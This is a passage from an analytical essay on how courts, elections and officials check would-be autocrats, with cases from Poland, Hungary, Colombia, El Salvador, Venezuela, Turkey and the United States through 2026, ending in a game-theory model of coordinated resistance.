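Once the Tribunal could no longer block it, Law and Justice used ordinary statutes to change the other courts. A 2017 law let the Sejm choose the 15 judges on the 25-member National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates new judges. Until then, other judges had chosen them. Another law lowered the retirement age at the Supreme Court from 70 to 65, which affected more than a third of its members. The party also created a new chamber to discipline judges. Law and Justice defended these changes as a way to make a closed profession answer to voters, and noted that politicians help choose judges in other democracies.

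In October 2018 the European Union's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend its change to judges' retirement rules while the case continued, and within weeks the Sejm reinstated the judges. Getting rid of the disciplinary chamber took longer. After Poland failed to comply with an order to stop the chamber's work, the court fined it €1 million a day from October 2021, and the EU withheld much larger sums in recovery money. The Sejm abolished the chamber in 2022.

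European judges had less effect on the Tribunal. In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the Council of Europe rather than the EU, found that a Tribunal bench containing one of the disputed judges was not a tribunal established by law. The Tribunal answered that the European Convention on Human Rights could not apply to it. It had already ruled in October 2021 that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with Poland's constitution. The EU court held that this ruling breached EU law, but only in December 2025, four years later. XYZ's *Poland's Constitutional Tribunal fails to meet the standards of an impartial court* reports that the EU court also found that the Tribunal was not independent and impartial, because of how three members and its former president were appointed.

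In *Wałęsa v. Poland* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights also asked Poland to fix its wider system of judicial appointments, and suspended similar cases to give it time. The suspension ended on 23 November 2026. About 1,600 Polish cases are pending, according to the Court's *End of adjournment in Polish "rule-of-law" cases* (2026). European courts could make particular changes expensive, but they could not appoint or remove Polish judges.

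### Why repair has been slow

Donald Tusk's coalition won the October 2023 election and promised to restore judicial independence. Law and Justice appointees still controlled the Tribunal, much of the Supreme Court and the judicial council, which Wojcik (2025) calls "illiberal enclaves". The coalition had enough votes to pass laws in the Sejm but not the three-fifths majority needed to override a president's veto.

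In 2024 parliament passed a law that would have let judges choose the council's judicial members again. Duda sent it to the Tribunal before signing it, and the Tribunal blocked it, as I-CONnect's *The National Council of the Judiciary in Poland* explains. Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice also supported, became president in August 2025 and vetoed a new version in February 2026. The coalition then bypassed him by using the 2017 law its opponents had passed. Assemblies of judges gave their views on the candidates, and in May the Sejm elected a new council.

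The judges already appointed were a harder problem. A bill passed in October 2026 would have cancelled the council's nominations from 2018 to May 2026, vacated those judges' posts and opened new competitions for them. Judges promoted in that period could have returned to their old jobs. Nawrocki vetoed the bill on 30 November. TVN24's *Karol Nawrocki zawetował ustawę praworządnościową* reports his argument that the constitution protects judges from removal and that an ordinary statute cannot undo their appointments as a group. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, replied that these people do not form a lawful court and that the state must pay compensation when they hear cases. Both arguments have force. Leaving the appointments alone rewards the party that broke the rules, but mass removal would give the next majority a precedent for clearing the courts again.

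The government stopped publishing the Tribunal's judgments and left vacancies open until it could fill enough of them to change the majority, according to I-CONnect's *The Rise of Illiberal Militant Constitutionalism*. In March 2026, with only nine of the 15 seats filled, the Sejm elected six judges, the news site Notes from Poland reported. President Nawrocki swore in two. The other four took their oaths in the Sejm, but the chief justice, Bogdan Święczkowski, a former national prosecutor who had joined the Tribunal under Law and Justice, turned them away. In May the Strasbourg court ordered the Tribunal to accept them. Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges* (2026) reports that the Tribunal denied that the Strasbourg court had authority and then ruled for Nawrocki.

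By October the Sejm had elected eight judges, a majority of the bench, but Nawrocki had sworn in only three. On 30 October the eight took control of the building. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended Święczkowski for a month, and police stopped him from entering, according to Notes from Poland's *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (2026). A chamber of the Supreme Court annulled the suspension, but police kept barring him and his deputy, according to Gândul's *Bătălia pentru controlul Tribunalului Constituțional din Polonia continuă*. In November the new leadership lifted Święczkowski's immunity from prosecution but refused to allow his arrest. It then suspended him for 12 months. Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026) quotes him rejecting this as the act of "robed usurpers".

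Jarosław Wyrembak, a Tribunal judge from the Law and Justice years, told Magyar Nemzet that the operation had abolished the separation of powers (*Kivéreztetés és rendőrkordon a lengyel Alkotmánybíróságnál*, 2026). In *The Rule of Law à la Carte*, Kwaśniewski (2026) accuses the European Commission of excusing conduct by Tusk that it would have condemned in a conservative. Boy (2026) observes more neutrally in *The Decision of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* that the two camps have switched positions.

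The 2026 dispute closely resembles the one in 2015, but this time the Sejm chose judges for seats that really were vacant. The Venice Commission also concluded in October that the president must accept their oaths, and that they can take them without him if he refuses, according to UA.News' *Maciej Berek takes oath in Sejm without Karol Nawrocki*. The government has the better case on the right to the seats. The takeover is harder to defend, because five of the eight judges who carried it out were parties to the dispute, and police who answer to a minister decided who could enter the court. A future government with a weaker claim could copy the method.

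### Colombia stops a third term

Álvaro Uribe, a conservative, became Colombia's president in 2002 and won a second term in 2006, after Congress amended the constitution to allow it and the Constitutional Court approved the amendment. He was still very popular when his supporters collected about four million signatures for a referendum on a third term, and Congress passed a law calling the vote.

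On 26 February 2010 the court struck the law down by seven votes to two. Many of its reasons were procedural. The organisers had spent more than six times the legal limit on the campaign for signatures, and Congress had changed the question. The text people signed would have let a two-term president return after a break, but the new wording let Uribe run immediately.

The judges also held that Congress and the voters may not use amendments to replace the constitution's essential structure. Colombia had timed the terms of many officials on the assumption that presidents would leave, so a president with 12 years in office could influence the choice of most of the people meant to check him, including constitutional judges, the chief prosecutor and the central bank's directors. Critics object that this limit on amendments lets unelected judges overrule a popular majority on a standard the constitution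 never spells out. The procedural defects gave the court a stronger legal basis for its decision, which Uribe accepted the same day. His former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, won the election.

The method of appointment helped keep Colombia's Constitutional Court independent. The Senate elects each of its nine judges from a list of three names. The president, the Supreme Court and the Council of State (the highest administrative court) each supply the lists for three seats. Uribe had supplied the lists for three of the judges who decided his case. Two of them sided with him in dissent, and the third voted against him. Even with all three, he would have needed at least two more votes from judges nominated by the other two courts.

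### El Salvador replaces its judges

El Salvador's constitution had several clauses against immediate re-election, but two thirds of the Legislative Assembly could choose and remove the judges who interpreted them. In February 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party, New Ideas, won 56 of the 84 seats, exactly two thirds. When the new Assembly first met on 1 May, it dismissed all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber, along with the attorney general. The judges ruled that night that their dismissal was unconstitutional. The Assembly ignored the ruling, and police escorted the judges' replacements into the building.

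Bukele's supporters said the removed judges had endangered lives by blocking his pandemic measures. But the constitution required specific legal grounds for removal, and the Assembly acted within hours, without giving the judges a real hearing. In September the new judges ruled that a president could seek a second consecutive term if he stepped aside six months before it began. Bukele won in February 2024 with about 85 per cent of the vote, after a sharp fall in gang violence under a state of emergency.

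The constitution still barred a third consecutive term. To amend it, one Assembly had to approve the change and another, elected later, had to ratify it. In January 2025 the Assembly ratified an amendment to this rule, so that three quarters of a single Assembly could change the constitution. On 31 July it used the new rule to abolish presidential term limits, lengthen the term from five years to six, and bring the next election forward to 2027, by 57 votes to 3. Bukele replied to critics that most developed countries let their head of government seek re-election indefinitely. Many parliamentary systems do, but their legislatures can dismiss a prime minister at any time, and their courts are usually harder to replace quickly.

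Uribe and Bukele both had large popular majorities, so popularity does not explain the different results. Uribe obeyed judges he could not quickly replace. Bukele's party could replace every judge in a single vote, so he never had to disobey a hostile court for long.

### The US tariff ruling

President Trump chose three of the nine Supreme Court justices, yet the court has ruled against him on important questions.

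In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on almost every trading partner. He relied on a law that lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the law did not let him tax imports, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. Two of Trump's appointees joined the majority. The dissenters pointed out that President Nixon had imposed a 10 per cent tariff under an earlier law with the same wording, and that courts had upheld it.

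Trump ended the emergency tariffs by executive order that day. He also announced a new 10 per cent global tariff under a section of the Trade Act of 1974 that no president had used before, and the next day said he would raise it to 15 per cent. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that this section caps tariffs at 15 per cent and limits them to 150 days. Other statutes allow longer tariffs but usually require an investigation first. Trump obeyed the ruling while keeping much of the policy. But the court denied him the power to impose tariffs with no fixed limit on rate or duration, which matters more to whether a faction can capture the state than the tariff on any given day.

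### Who can dismiss a regulator?

Congress created many American agencies with several commissioners, whom a president could remove only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The leading example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud. The Supreme Court had upheld its commissioners' protection from removal in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members because keeping them did not fit his priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

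On 29 June 2026, the court overruled the 1935 decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority accepted the argument that Trump's supporters had made about the inspectors general, that a president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises executive power. It held that the FTC exercises this power when it issues binding rules, judges complaints and sues companies. The majority also relied on its understanding that the First Congress had accepted the president's power of dismissal in 1789.

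On one reading, the decision restores the separation of powers by making commissioners answer to an elected president. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, thought this restoration was incomplete. He was concerned that agencies also hold large legislative and judicial powers, all of which the president now controls (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Gorsuch wants those powers returned to Congress and the courts.

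The three dissenters thought the ruling removed a check. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the Constitution does not mention dismissal, that early opinion was divided, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. Congress may have given these agencies broad powers only because no president could direct them. It cannot easily take those powers back, since a president would probably veto the bill. Montesquieu's warning about combining powers gives some support to both readings. The FTC already made rules, enforced them and judged cases, and the court has now put one person in charge of all three. Until Congress takes up Gorsuch's proposal, the ruling concentrates power.

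Dozens of agencies have similar protections, including the one that supervises union elections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require more than a bare majority of commissioners to approve an action. On a five-member commission split three to two, a four-vote rule would give the minority party a veto. But the rule would have to require four votes even when seats are vacant, because a president could otherwise remove the veto by dismissing the minority members and not replacing them.

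In a companion case, *Trump v. Cook*, the court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in office while her lawsuit continues. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over alleged false statements on mortgage documents, which she denies. The majority found that he had probably acted unlawfully because he had not given her the evidence and a proper chance to respond. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority also accepted the central bank's independence because of a tradition going back to the first national banks. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only monetary policy deserves such protection, and the majority's historical answer gives other regulators little basis for claiming it.

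### Do officials obey lower courts?

Trump complied with the Supreme Court on tariffs, and Cook kept her post. The administration's compliance with lower courts has been worse. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* examined 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration, and found accusations of defying or frustrating court orders in 57 of them, about a third. Accusations come from opponents and can be wrong, but judges made some of the findings themselves. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal trial judge in Minnesota and an appointee of George W. Bush, listed 96 orders in 74 cases that the immigration enforcement agency had violated that month. Most such cases concerned people in detention, who can be transferred to another state or deported during a delay of a few days.

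Government lawyers blamed an overwhelming caseload, and the administration accused judges of obstructing policies that voters had chosen. The administration also won most of its emergency appeals to the Supreme Court in 2025, so many of the lower-court orders did not last. In one of those appeals, *Trump v. CASA*, the justices largely stopped trial judges from suspending a policy nationwide in a single ruling. People harmed by a policy now more often have to sue separately or as a group, so the government risks less each time it disobeys an order.

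Courts are slow to punish officials who disobey them. In March 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered the government to turn back planes carrying Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador, but the planes did not return. He later found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt, but an appeals panel threw out that finding in August. The marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, so a judge may need the executive's help to punish executive officials.

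### Established courts and the survival of democracy

Gibler and Randazzo's *Testing the Effects of Independent Judiciaries on the Likelihood of Democratic Backsliding* (2011) is the best-known statistical test of whether courts protect democracy. It compared judicial constraints in 163 countries between 1960 and 2000 and found that countries with established independent judiciaries were less likely to move towards authoritarian rule. Among countries that were not democracies, those with established independent judiciaries were also less likely to see their regimes collapse. New courts were associated with more collapses, which suggests that judges need time to build enough support to deter disobedience.

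The study cannot show that the courts caused the stability. Governments that respect elections also tend to leave judges alone, and new courts often appear just after a revolution or transition, when a regime is fragile anyway. The data end in 2000, before most of the incremental takeovers of this century.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had been hearing cases for almost 30 years when the Law and Justice party took it over, so age alone did not protect it. Voters removed the party from government in 2023 even though its appointees still controlled the court.

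## Elections when the government has changed the rules in its favour

Law and Justice lost power in Poland under an electoral system it had mostly inherited. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz wrote its own electoral law in 2011, drew the districts, and kept adjusting both over the next 14 years. Voters still removed Fidesz in April 2026. For that to happen, enough people had to want to punish the government, their votes had to turn into seats, and Orbán had to leave office. A government can stay in power by blocking any one of these steps.

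### Will voters punish their own side?

Surveys that ask Americans whether they support democracy are a poor guide to what they would give up for it, since more than 85 per cent agree that it is better than any other form of government. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, tested this in August and September 2018 by asking 1,691 American voters to choose between invented candidates for a state legislature in 16 pairs. The researchers assigned each candidate's age, race, job, party and policies at random. In seven of the pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as cutting the number of polling stations in areas that supported the other party, or telling the governor to ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The descriptions used neutral wording, but in an earlier survey the vast majority of the same respondents had recognised these practices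 as undemocratic.

Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost an average of 11.7 percentage points, falling from 50 per cent of the vote to 38.3. Party loyalty protected many of them. In contests between a Democrat and a Republican, 63.1 per cent of respondents chose their own party's candidate when neither candidate took an undemocratic position, and 54.8 per cent still did when their own candidate took one. Only about 13 per cent of a party's voters therefore switched to the other party's candidate. Democrats and Republicans were about equally lenient towards their own candidates.

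Graham and Svolik then kept only the pairs that resembled real elections, with the Republican to the right of the Democrat on both economic and social policy. The penalty fell to 3.5 points. Later work often quotes this figure, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.6 to 9.5, so the true penalty could be zero or not far below the overall average.

Their model explains why the distance between candidates matters so much. Voters dislike a candidate by the square of the distance between the candidate's position and their own, plus a fixed amount if the candidate is undemocratic. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 10 and the fixed amount is 4. If the candidates stand at 4 and 6, and the one at 6 turns undemocratic, a voter at 6 is undecided, because they dislike the offender by 4 for the violation and the other candidate by 2² = 4 for distance. Everyone between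 5 and 6 switches, and the offender's vote share drops from 50 per cent to 40. If the candidates stand at 1 and 9, and the one at 9 commits the same violation, only the voters between 5 and 5.25 switch, and the offender loses 2.5 percentage points. Voters care equally about democracy in both cases, but those closer to the offender give up more on policy by switching when the candidates are further apart.

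Graham and Svolik also examined a real election, Montana's special election for the US House in May 2017. The day before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Most Montanans had already voted by absentee ballot, so the assault could not have affected their votes. By comparing absentee and election-day votes in 87 precincts, they estimated that the assault lowered Gianforte's vote share among election-day voters by 3.6 percentage points. The drop was largest in politically mixed precincts, and he still won. Some of the voters who turned against him may have objected to the violence more than to the attack on the press.

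Later experiments qualify the earlier findings but do not overturn them. Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline*, combined the results of many such studies and found that respondents reliably punish undemocratic behaviour, but warned that this average obscures an important subset of contests. According to *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), American voters penalise several violations whichever party commits them, and are most divided over voter-identification laws. In one experiment it describes, the partisan gap in respondents' reactions more than doubled among people who had first listed ways the other party threatened them. *The demand side of democratic backsliding* found that Polish voters with a more liberal understanding of democracy were more likely to punish offenders, including those from their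 own party.

A hypothetical ballot also leaves out the many other ways citizens can show discontent, according to *Democracy I like*. The experimenters told every respondent about the violation, whereas a government that dominates television can keep many voters from hearing about one.

In a Yale press release, *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), Svolik said that if so few voters punish undemocratic conduct in one of the oldest democracies, nobody should be surprised that voters failed to stop aspiring autocrats in Turkey, Hungary or Venezuela. But voters in all three countries had already turned against such a government or have done so since. In March 2019 the opposition candidate Ekrem İmamoğlu won the race for mayor of Istanbul by about 14,000 votes. The electoral board annulled the result, and he won the rerun in June by about 800,000. An annulled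 election is easy to notice, but in the American experiment voters penalised candidates least for less dramatic steps, such as banning a protest, ruling by executive order or redrawing districts to gain two seats. An incremental takeover consists largely of steps like executive orders and redistricting.

Hungarian voters re-elected Fidesz three times. *Who tolerates democratic backsliding* (2023), which reports a candidate-choice experiment in Hungary, treats voters' attitudes as the explanation for their failure to punish leaders who erode democracy. The way Hungary counts votes is also part of the explanation.

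### Hungary's electoral law of 2011

Hungary's 2011 electoral law cut parliament to 199 seats, with 106 elected in single-member districts and 93 from national lists. It also abolished the second round previously held in districts where no candidate won a majority. The candidate with the most votes now wins the district, even with 40 per cent, so opposition parties can no longer compete in a first round and then unite behind the strongest of them.

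Each voter living in Hungary has one vote for a district candidate and another for a national list. Many countries with such mixed systems use the list seats to compensate parties that lost in the districts. Hungary compensates the winners too. Suppose party A takes 25,000 votes in a district, party B 20,000 and party C 5,000. A wins the seat, and B and C add their votes to their national totals. But A needed only 20,001 votes to win, so it adds the other 4,999 to its national total. This rule gave Fidesz about six extra seats in 2014, when it finished with 133, the exact number needed for a two-thirds majority.

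Parliament also wrote the district boundaries into a cardinal law, so changing them takes a two-thirds vote. In December 2024 Fidesz redrew some of them, reducing Budapest, where its opponents were strong, from 18 districts to 16 and increasing the surrounding Pest County from 12 to 14. The government cited population shifts. The Council of Europe's parliamentary observers accepted that these shifts may have justified a review, but criticised the process as fast, opaque and lacking independent experts (Hispán 2026, *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*).

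The table compares the seats Fidesz and its small ally won with the number that would have matched their share of the list vote.

| Election | Share of list vote | Districts won (of 106) | Total seats (of 199) | Share of seats | Seats in proportion to votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 44.9% | 96 | 133 | 66.8% | 89 |
| 2018 | 49.3% | 91 | 133 | 66.8% | 98 |
| 2022 | 54.1% | 87 | 135 | 67.8% | 108 |
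| 2026 | 38.6% | 10 | 52 | 26.1% | 77 |

In 2014 a minority of voters gave Fidesz the power to change the constitution. Its main opponents were a left-wing alliance with about 26 per cent of the vote and the far-right party Jobbik with about 20, and neither would stand aside for the other. As the opposition later learned to cooperate, Fidesz won fewer districts even though its share of the vote rose. The division among its opponents therefore explains much of its success in 2014, and the electoral law magnified the effect of that division.

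### Media, public money and referees

Seats also depend on what voters hear during the campaign. Pro-government outlets make up more than 80 per cent of Hungary's traditional media, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), a joint project of six civil society groups. During the 2026 campaign, the main public television channel gave the government about 43 per cent of its news airtime and Fidesz another 22 per cent. The opposition party Tisza received about 29 per cent, and most of that coverage was negative.

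The government could also campaign with public money. A 2018 amendment exempted state communications from the campaign rules, so ministries and state companies could pay for mailings and billboards that echoed Fidesz's messages. In June 2025 parliament abolished limits on campaign spending. It had also sharply increased funding for parliamentary groups, but Tisza, a new party, had no such group. Eoghan Murphy, who led one of the international observer missions, said in OSCE PA's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026) that candidates could campaign freely but the framework gave them no fair basis for competing.

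Complaints went to Hungary's National Election Commission. Parliament elects its seven permanent members by a two-thirds majority for nine-year terms. ODIHR's *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections, 12 April 2026* (2026) explains that parties can also send delegates, but a 2022 amendment took the vote away from delegates of parties outside parliament. Tisza, the main challenger, was outside parliament, so its delegate could speak but not vote. The highest ordinary court found violations in several disputes over public broadcasting, but the Constitutional Court, whose judges Fidesz had chosen, reportedly annulled those judgments.

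### Why Fidesz lost on 12 April 2026

Tisza, a centre-right party led by Péter Magyar, won 53.2 per cent of the list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, on a record turnout of 79.6 per cent. Near-complete counts on election night had given it 138 seats, but late ballots reversed the result in three districts. Fidesz received about 600,000 fewer votes than in 2022, while total list votes rose by about 700,000, so Tisza probably gained both former Fidesz voters and people who had not voted last time. OSW found that turnout grew most where Tisza already expected to do well, contrary to an old assumption that high turnout helped Fidesz.

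Political Capital gives most weight to the economy, arguing that Orbán's system depended on continually showing that most of society supported it, and that economic crises had eroded that majority. The timing suggests that hardship alone was not enough to unite voters behind an opposition party. Annual inflation peaked above 25 per cent in early 2023, but for another year the strongest opposition party polled no higher than about 20 per cent, apparently because many dissatisfied voters saw nobody worth voting for.

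Péter Magyar offered Fidesz's voters an alternative much closer to them than the parties of the left. In Graham and Svolik's model, voters punish a violation of democratic rules more when such an alternative exists. Magyar was a member of Fidesz and the former husband of Judit Varga, who as justice minister had countersigned the president's pardon of a man convicted in a child-abuse case. When Hungarians learned of the pardon in February 2024, he resigned his state posts and accused the government of large-scale corruption. Less than three months after announcing that he would form a party, he led the little-known Tisza to nearly 30 per cent of the vote in the European election. He was a conservative who kept his distance from Ukraine and did not ask foreign leaders for support, which made it harder to prove the charge that he served foreign interests. But his rise coincided with the pardon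 scandal, so it is hard to separate his own appeal from the scandal's effect.

Opposition unity only partly explains the 2026 result. Six parties ranging from the left to Jobbik ran together in 2022, and Fidesz beat them by about 20 points. In 2026 most of the smaller parties withdrew, including the Socialists, who said that only the strongest challenger could overcome "legalised cheating". Five parties ran national lists, the fewest since 1990, and the two that missed the threshold took under 3 per cent between them. Tisza therefore avoided the split in the opposition vote that had helped Fidesz in 2014. But the smaller parties withdrew largely because Tisza had already taken their voters, so unity was as much a result of Tisza's rise as a cause of it.

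Fidesz's electoral law enlarged Tisza's majority in Hungary's 2026 election, but Tisza would have won a majority under strict proportionality too, with about 106 seats from the same votes. Under Fidesz's law, it took 96 of the 106 districts with 55 per cent of the district vote. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, calls the result a mirror image of 2022, when Fidesz turned a similar share of the vote into two thirds of the seats. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) cites an estimate by Political Capital that Tisza would have comfortably reached two thirds even without compensation for winners, the most criticised rule. The system was built to reward the largest party, so it favoured Fidesz only while Fidesz was the largest. Similarly, new district lines failed to save some Florida Republicans in the US midterms.

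Fidesz's control of the media failed because Tisza could reach voters through social media and in person. Before the campaign, the large online platforms had restricted paid political advertising, which Fidesz had used to dominate social media. Fidesz politicians then posted about twice as much as Tisza's, but Tisza's candidates reached two to three times as many people. Magyar also toured the country and spoke to voters directly, without state television editing what he said. The economy seems to have created the discontent, and Magyar seems to have turned it into support for the opposition, but a single election cannot show how much each contributed.

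### What Tisza has done with two thirds

Fidesz had required a two-thirds vote to change many of its policies and appointments, and Tisza had the two-thirds majority needed to change them. Poland's coalition, by contrast, has struggled for three years against presidential vetoes. Magyar took office in May 2026, and within days his government ended the state of danger under which Orbán had ruled by decree. Parliament closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which had targeted critics and independent media in the name of fighting foreign influence. The new government also suspended the news service of public television and radio while it reorganised them.

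Some of the other changes are harder to judge. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting years already served. According to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), this in practice bars Orbán from returning. An amendment of 13 July, passed by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session, limited members of parliament to 12 years. The limit applies to all members, but most of Tisza's are new, while the leader of the Fidesz group, Gergely Gulyás, announced his resignation because he could not stand again. Constitutional judges must now retire at 70, according to Xinhua's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026).

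The same amendment was aimed at President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had elected in 2024. He could send bills to the Constitutional Court, and the new majority feared he would obstruct its reforms. Under the amendment, parliament could remove him if he refused to sign a constitutional change. ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) reports Gulyás's objection that the amendment "breaks up the legal system". Magyar answered that he had repeatedly promised voters he would remove Sulyok and had won by a landslide. Sulyok signed reluctantly and left office on 20 July. Kyiv Independent's *Hungarian parliament elects new president after ousting Orban ally* (2026) reports that Fidesz does not recognise his dismissal.

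In August parliament replaced him with András Baka. Fidesz had removed Baka as chief justice more than a decade earlier, and the European Court of Human Rights found the removal unlawful. Baka warned that political change should not come through "revenge" (AP, 2026).

Magyar has a better claim to a mandate than Fidesz had in 2011, because he campaigned on dismantling its system, while Fidesz had not told voters about its new constitution. But a majority with a mandate can still be dangerous. Sadurski writes that Magyar has chosen to "fight fire with fire", using the supermajority powers that Fidesz built. Hispán warned the new government against replacing one form of political dominance with another.

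The next constitution and electoral law will be a better test of Magyar's government than any dismissal. In December 2026 the government opened consultations on drafting the constitution. Fakti.bg's *Péter Magyar launches process for a new constitution of Hungary* (2026) describes a planned council of 40 members. The governing party would choose 10, opposition groups in parliament six, and parties outside parliament four. Lawyers, academics and civil society groups would supply the rest. This process is far more open than the one in 2011, but the council would only advise, and the government would write the text. Magyar also intends to hold a referendum on the constitution and wants new election rules before the next election.

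He would like the new constitution to be harder to amend, so that not every two-thirds majority can rewrite it. The proposal addresses a real weakness, but like Fidesz's cardinal laws, it could bind later governments to one party's text. Support from outside Tisza would make the proposal much easier to defend. Tisza would lose more from a fairer electoral law, since the present one would again give it the winner's bonus if it came first.

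### When the loser refuses to leave

Orbán conceded on election night. He had lost by more than 900,000 votes, and observers judged the voting positively at 99 per cent of the polling stations they visited. Hispán attributes the concession partly to the speed of the count, which left little time for rival claims to spread.

In Venezuela, a clear result was not enough to remove the government. In the presidential election of 28 July 2024, President Nicolás Maduro faced Edmundo González, a retired diplomat, after the government barred González's better-known ally, María Corina Machado, from running. The electoral council, which Maduro's allies controlled, declared Maduro the winner with about 51 per cent of the vote but never published the results from each polling station.

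The opposition had prepared for this. After the polls close, each Venezuelan voting machine prints a tally sheet with its totals and an identifying code, and party witnesses may keep a copy. Volunteers collected more than 80 per cent of the sheets, scanned them and put them online. These sheets showed about 7.3 million votes for González and 3.3 million for Maduro. The missing sheets would have covered roughly another 2 million votes, so González would have won even if all of those had gone to Maduro. The Carter Center, an American organisation that had sent observers, said the election could not be considered democratic.

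The supreme court endorsed Maduro's claim to have won, the police arrested about 2,000 people after protests, and González fled to Spain in September after a court ordered his arrest. Maduro stayed in power and began a new term in January 2025. He left office a year later only because US forces seized him, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. By publishing the tally sheets, the opposition had made the government's claim of victory unbelievable, but the people who ran the courts, the police and the army continued to obey Maduro.

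Whether a leader accepts defeat also depends on what would happen to them after leaving office. Suppose a leader values staying in power at 100, leaving peacefully at 30, and trying to stay but failing at −50, because failure would mean prison. If p is the chance of success, refusing to leave is worth 100p − 50(1 − p), which exceeds 30 only if p is above about 53 per cent. But if leaving also means prison, refusing is better at any chance of success above zero. Maduro faced drug-trafficking charges in the United States and could expect prosecution at home. Orbán remained free after his defeat, and in July he flew to the United States to watch the World Cup. He also kept a party with 52 seats and a large network of supporters.

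Magyar's government has set up a new authority to investigate financial abuses under Orbán. Letting officials keep stolen money would reward theft, but if defeat usually leads to prison, the next government facing defeat will have more reason to resist giving up power. Trials that outsiders accept as fair reduce this problem, because they threaten only leaders who have committed crimes.

### Removing the challenger before the vote

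A government that doubts it could ignore an election defeat has reason to act before the vote. Ekrem İmamoğlu, who was re-elected mayor of Istanbul in 2024, was widely seen as the strongest challenger to Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. On 18 March 2025 Istanbul University cancelled his degree, and Turkey's constitution requires presidential candidates to have one. Police detained him the next morning. On 23 March, the day his party held a vote to make him its presidential candidate, a court jailed him pending trial on corruption charges. Prosecutors later sought a sentence of more than 2,000 years. İmamoğlu denies the charges, and the government says the courts act independently.

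The criminal case against İmamoğlu has already kept him from campaigning normally for Turkey's next presidential election, which is not due until 2028, without any need to tamper with ballots. The charges may or may not have substance, but the loss of his degree would keep him off the ballot even if the court acquitted him.

Excluding one candidate does not always work, as Machado's supporters showed by voting for González instead. But it forces the opposition to start again with someone less well known, who has been warned what to expect. Hungary's new term limit also keeps a rival from the highest office, but Orbán is free, Fidesz can nominate someone else, and the same limit will remove Magyar after eight years.

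Unlike İmamoğlu, Magyar had immunity from prosecution as a member of the European Parliament, which in October 2025 refused a Hungarian request to lift it. If the Parliament had agreed, he might have spent the campaign in court.

### How much one defeat proves

Hungary's election shows that a government that controls most media, public money and the electoral map has a large advantage but can still lose. Fidesz could make the contest unfair but could not rig the result, because officials still counted the votes honestly and opponents could still organise. Once a rival was well ahead, the electoral law that had given Fidesz its supermajorities gave that rival the power to dismantle what Fidesz had built.

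It is hard to generalise from this result because Tisza finished more than 14 points ahead, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had led by two. Fidesz might have kept a majority of the seats with fewer votes, or a few close districts might have decided the outcome, with disputes going to a commission and a constitutional court that Fidesz had filled with its own appointees. Fidesz had also won three elections under the same law, which kept it in government for 12 years before this defeat. After the third win, in 2022, a researcher could have concluded that voters could not remove such a government, and would have had better evidence than the single result that now suggests they can.

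Hungary also belongs to the European Union, which had frozen about €18 billion of its funds over the rule of law. This gave voters a reason to change the government and Orbán a reason to avoid an open break with the EU. Turkey and Venezuela are not members. Comparing elections that incumbents lost with those they won can also mislead, because incumbents choose which elections to allow. An incumbent who expects to lose may jail the challenger or prepare to ignore the count, so the governments that permit a real contest tend to be those that expect to win or have little to fear from losing. Orbán's defeat may also lead other incumbents to take such steps sooner. Hungary is one case, and records from many countries are needed to tell whether governments that change the rules in their favour usually lose elections.

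## Soldiers, police and officials who must carry out orders

Maduro could ignore his defeat in Venezuela's 2024 election because soldiers, police officers and judges kept obeying him. Every legal safeguard depends on people to carry it out. A court can order a prisoner's release, but a guard has to unlock the door. An election commission can certify a winner, but officials have to hand over the files, and the troops at the palace have to let the new president in.

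This dependence also limits rulers. Nobody can close a parliament or falsify a national vote alone, and each person whose help is needed can refuse. Refusing alone is dangerous, so each person's decision depends heavily on what they expect others to do.

### Why resistance needs agreement

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats policing rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. Weingast argues that because no higher power can force a government to respect its constitution, constitutional limits last only if officials find it in their own interest to respect them.

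Suppose a ruler tries to violate the rights of two groups, A and B. Each group loses 3 if the violation succeeds, and a group that resists loses 1 either way. Resistance works only if both groups join. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B resists | B stands aside |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | −1, −1 | −4, −3 |
| **A stands aside** | −3, −4 | −3, −3 |

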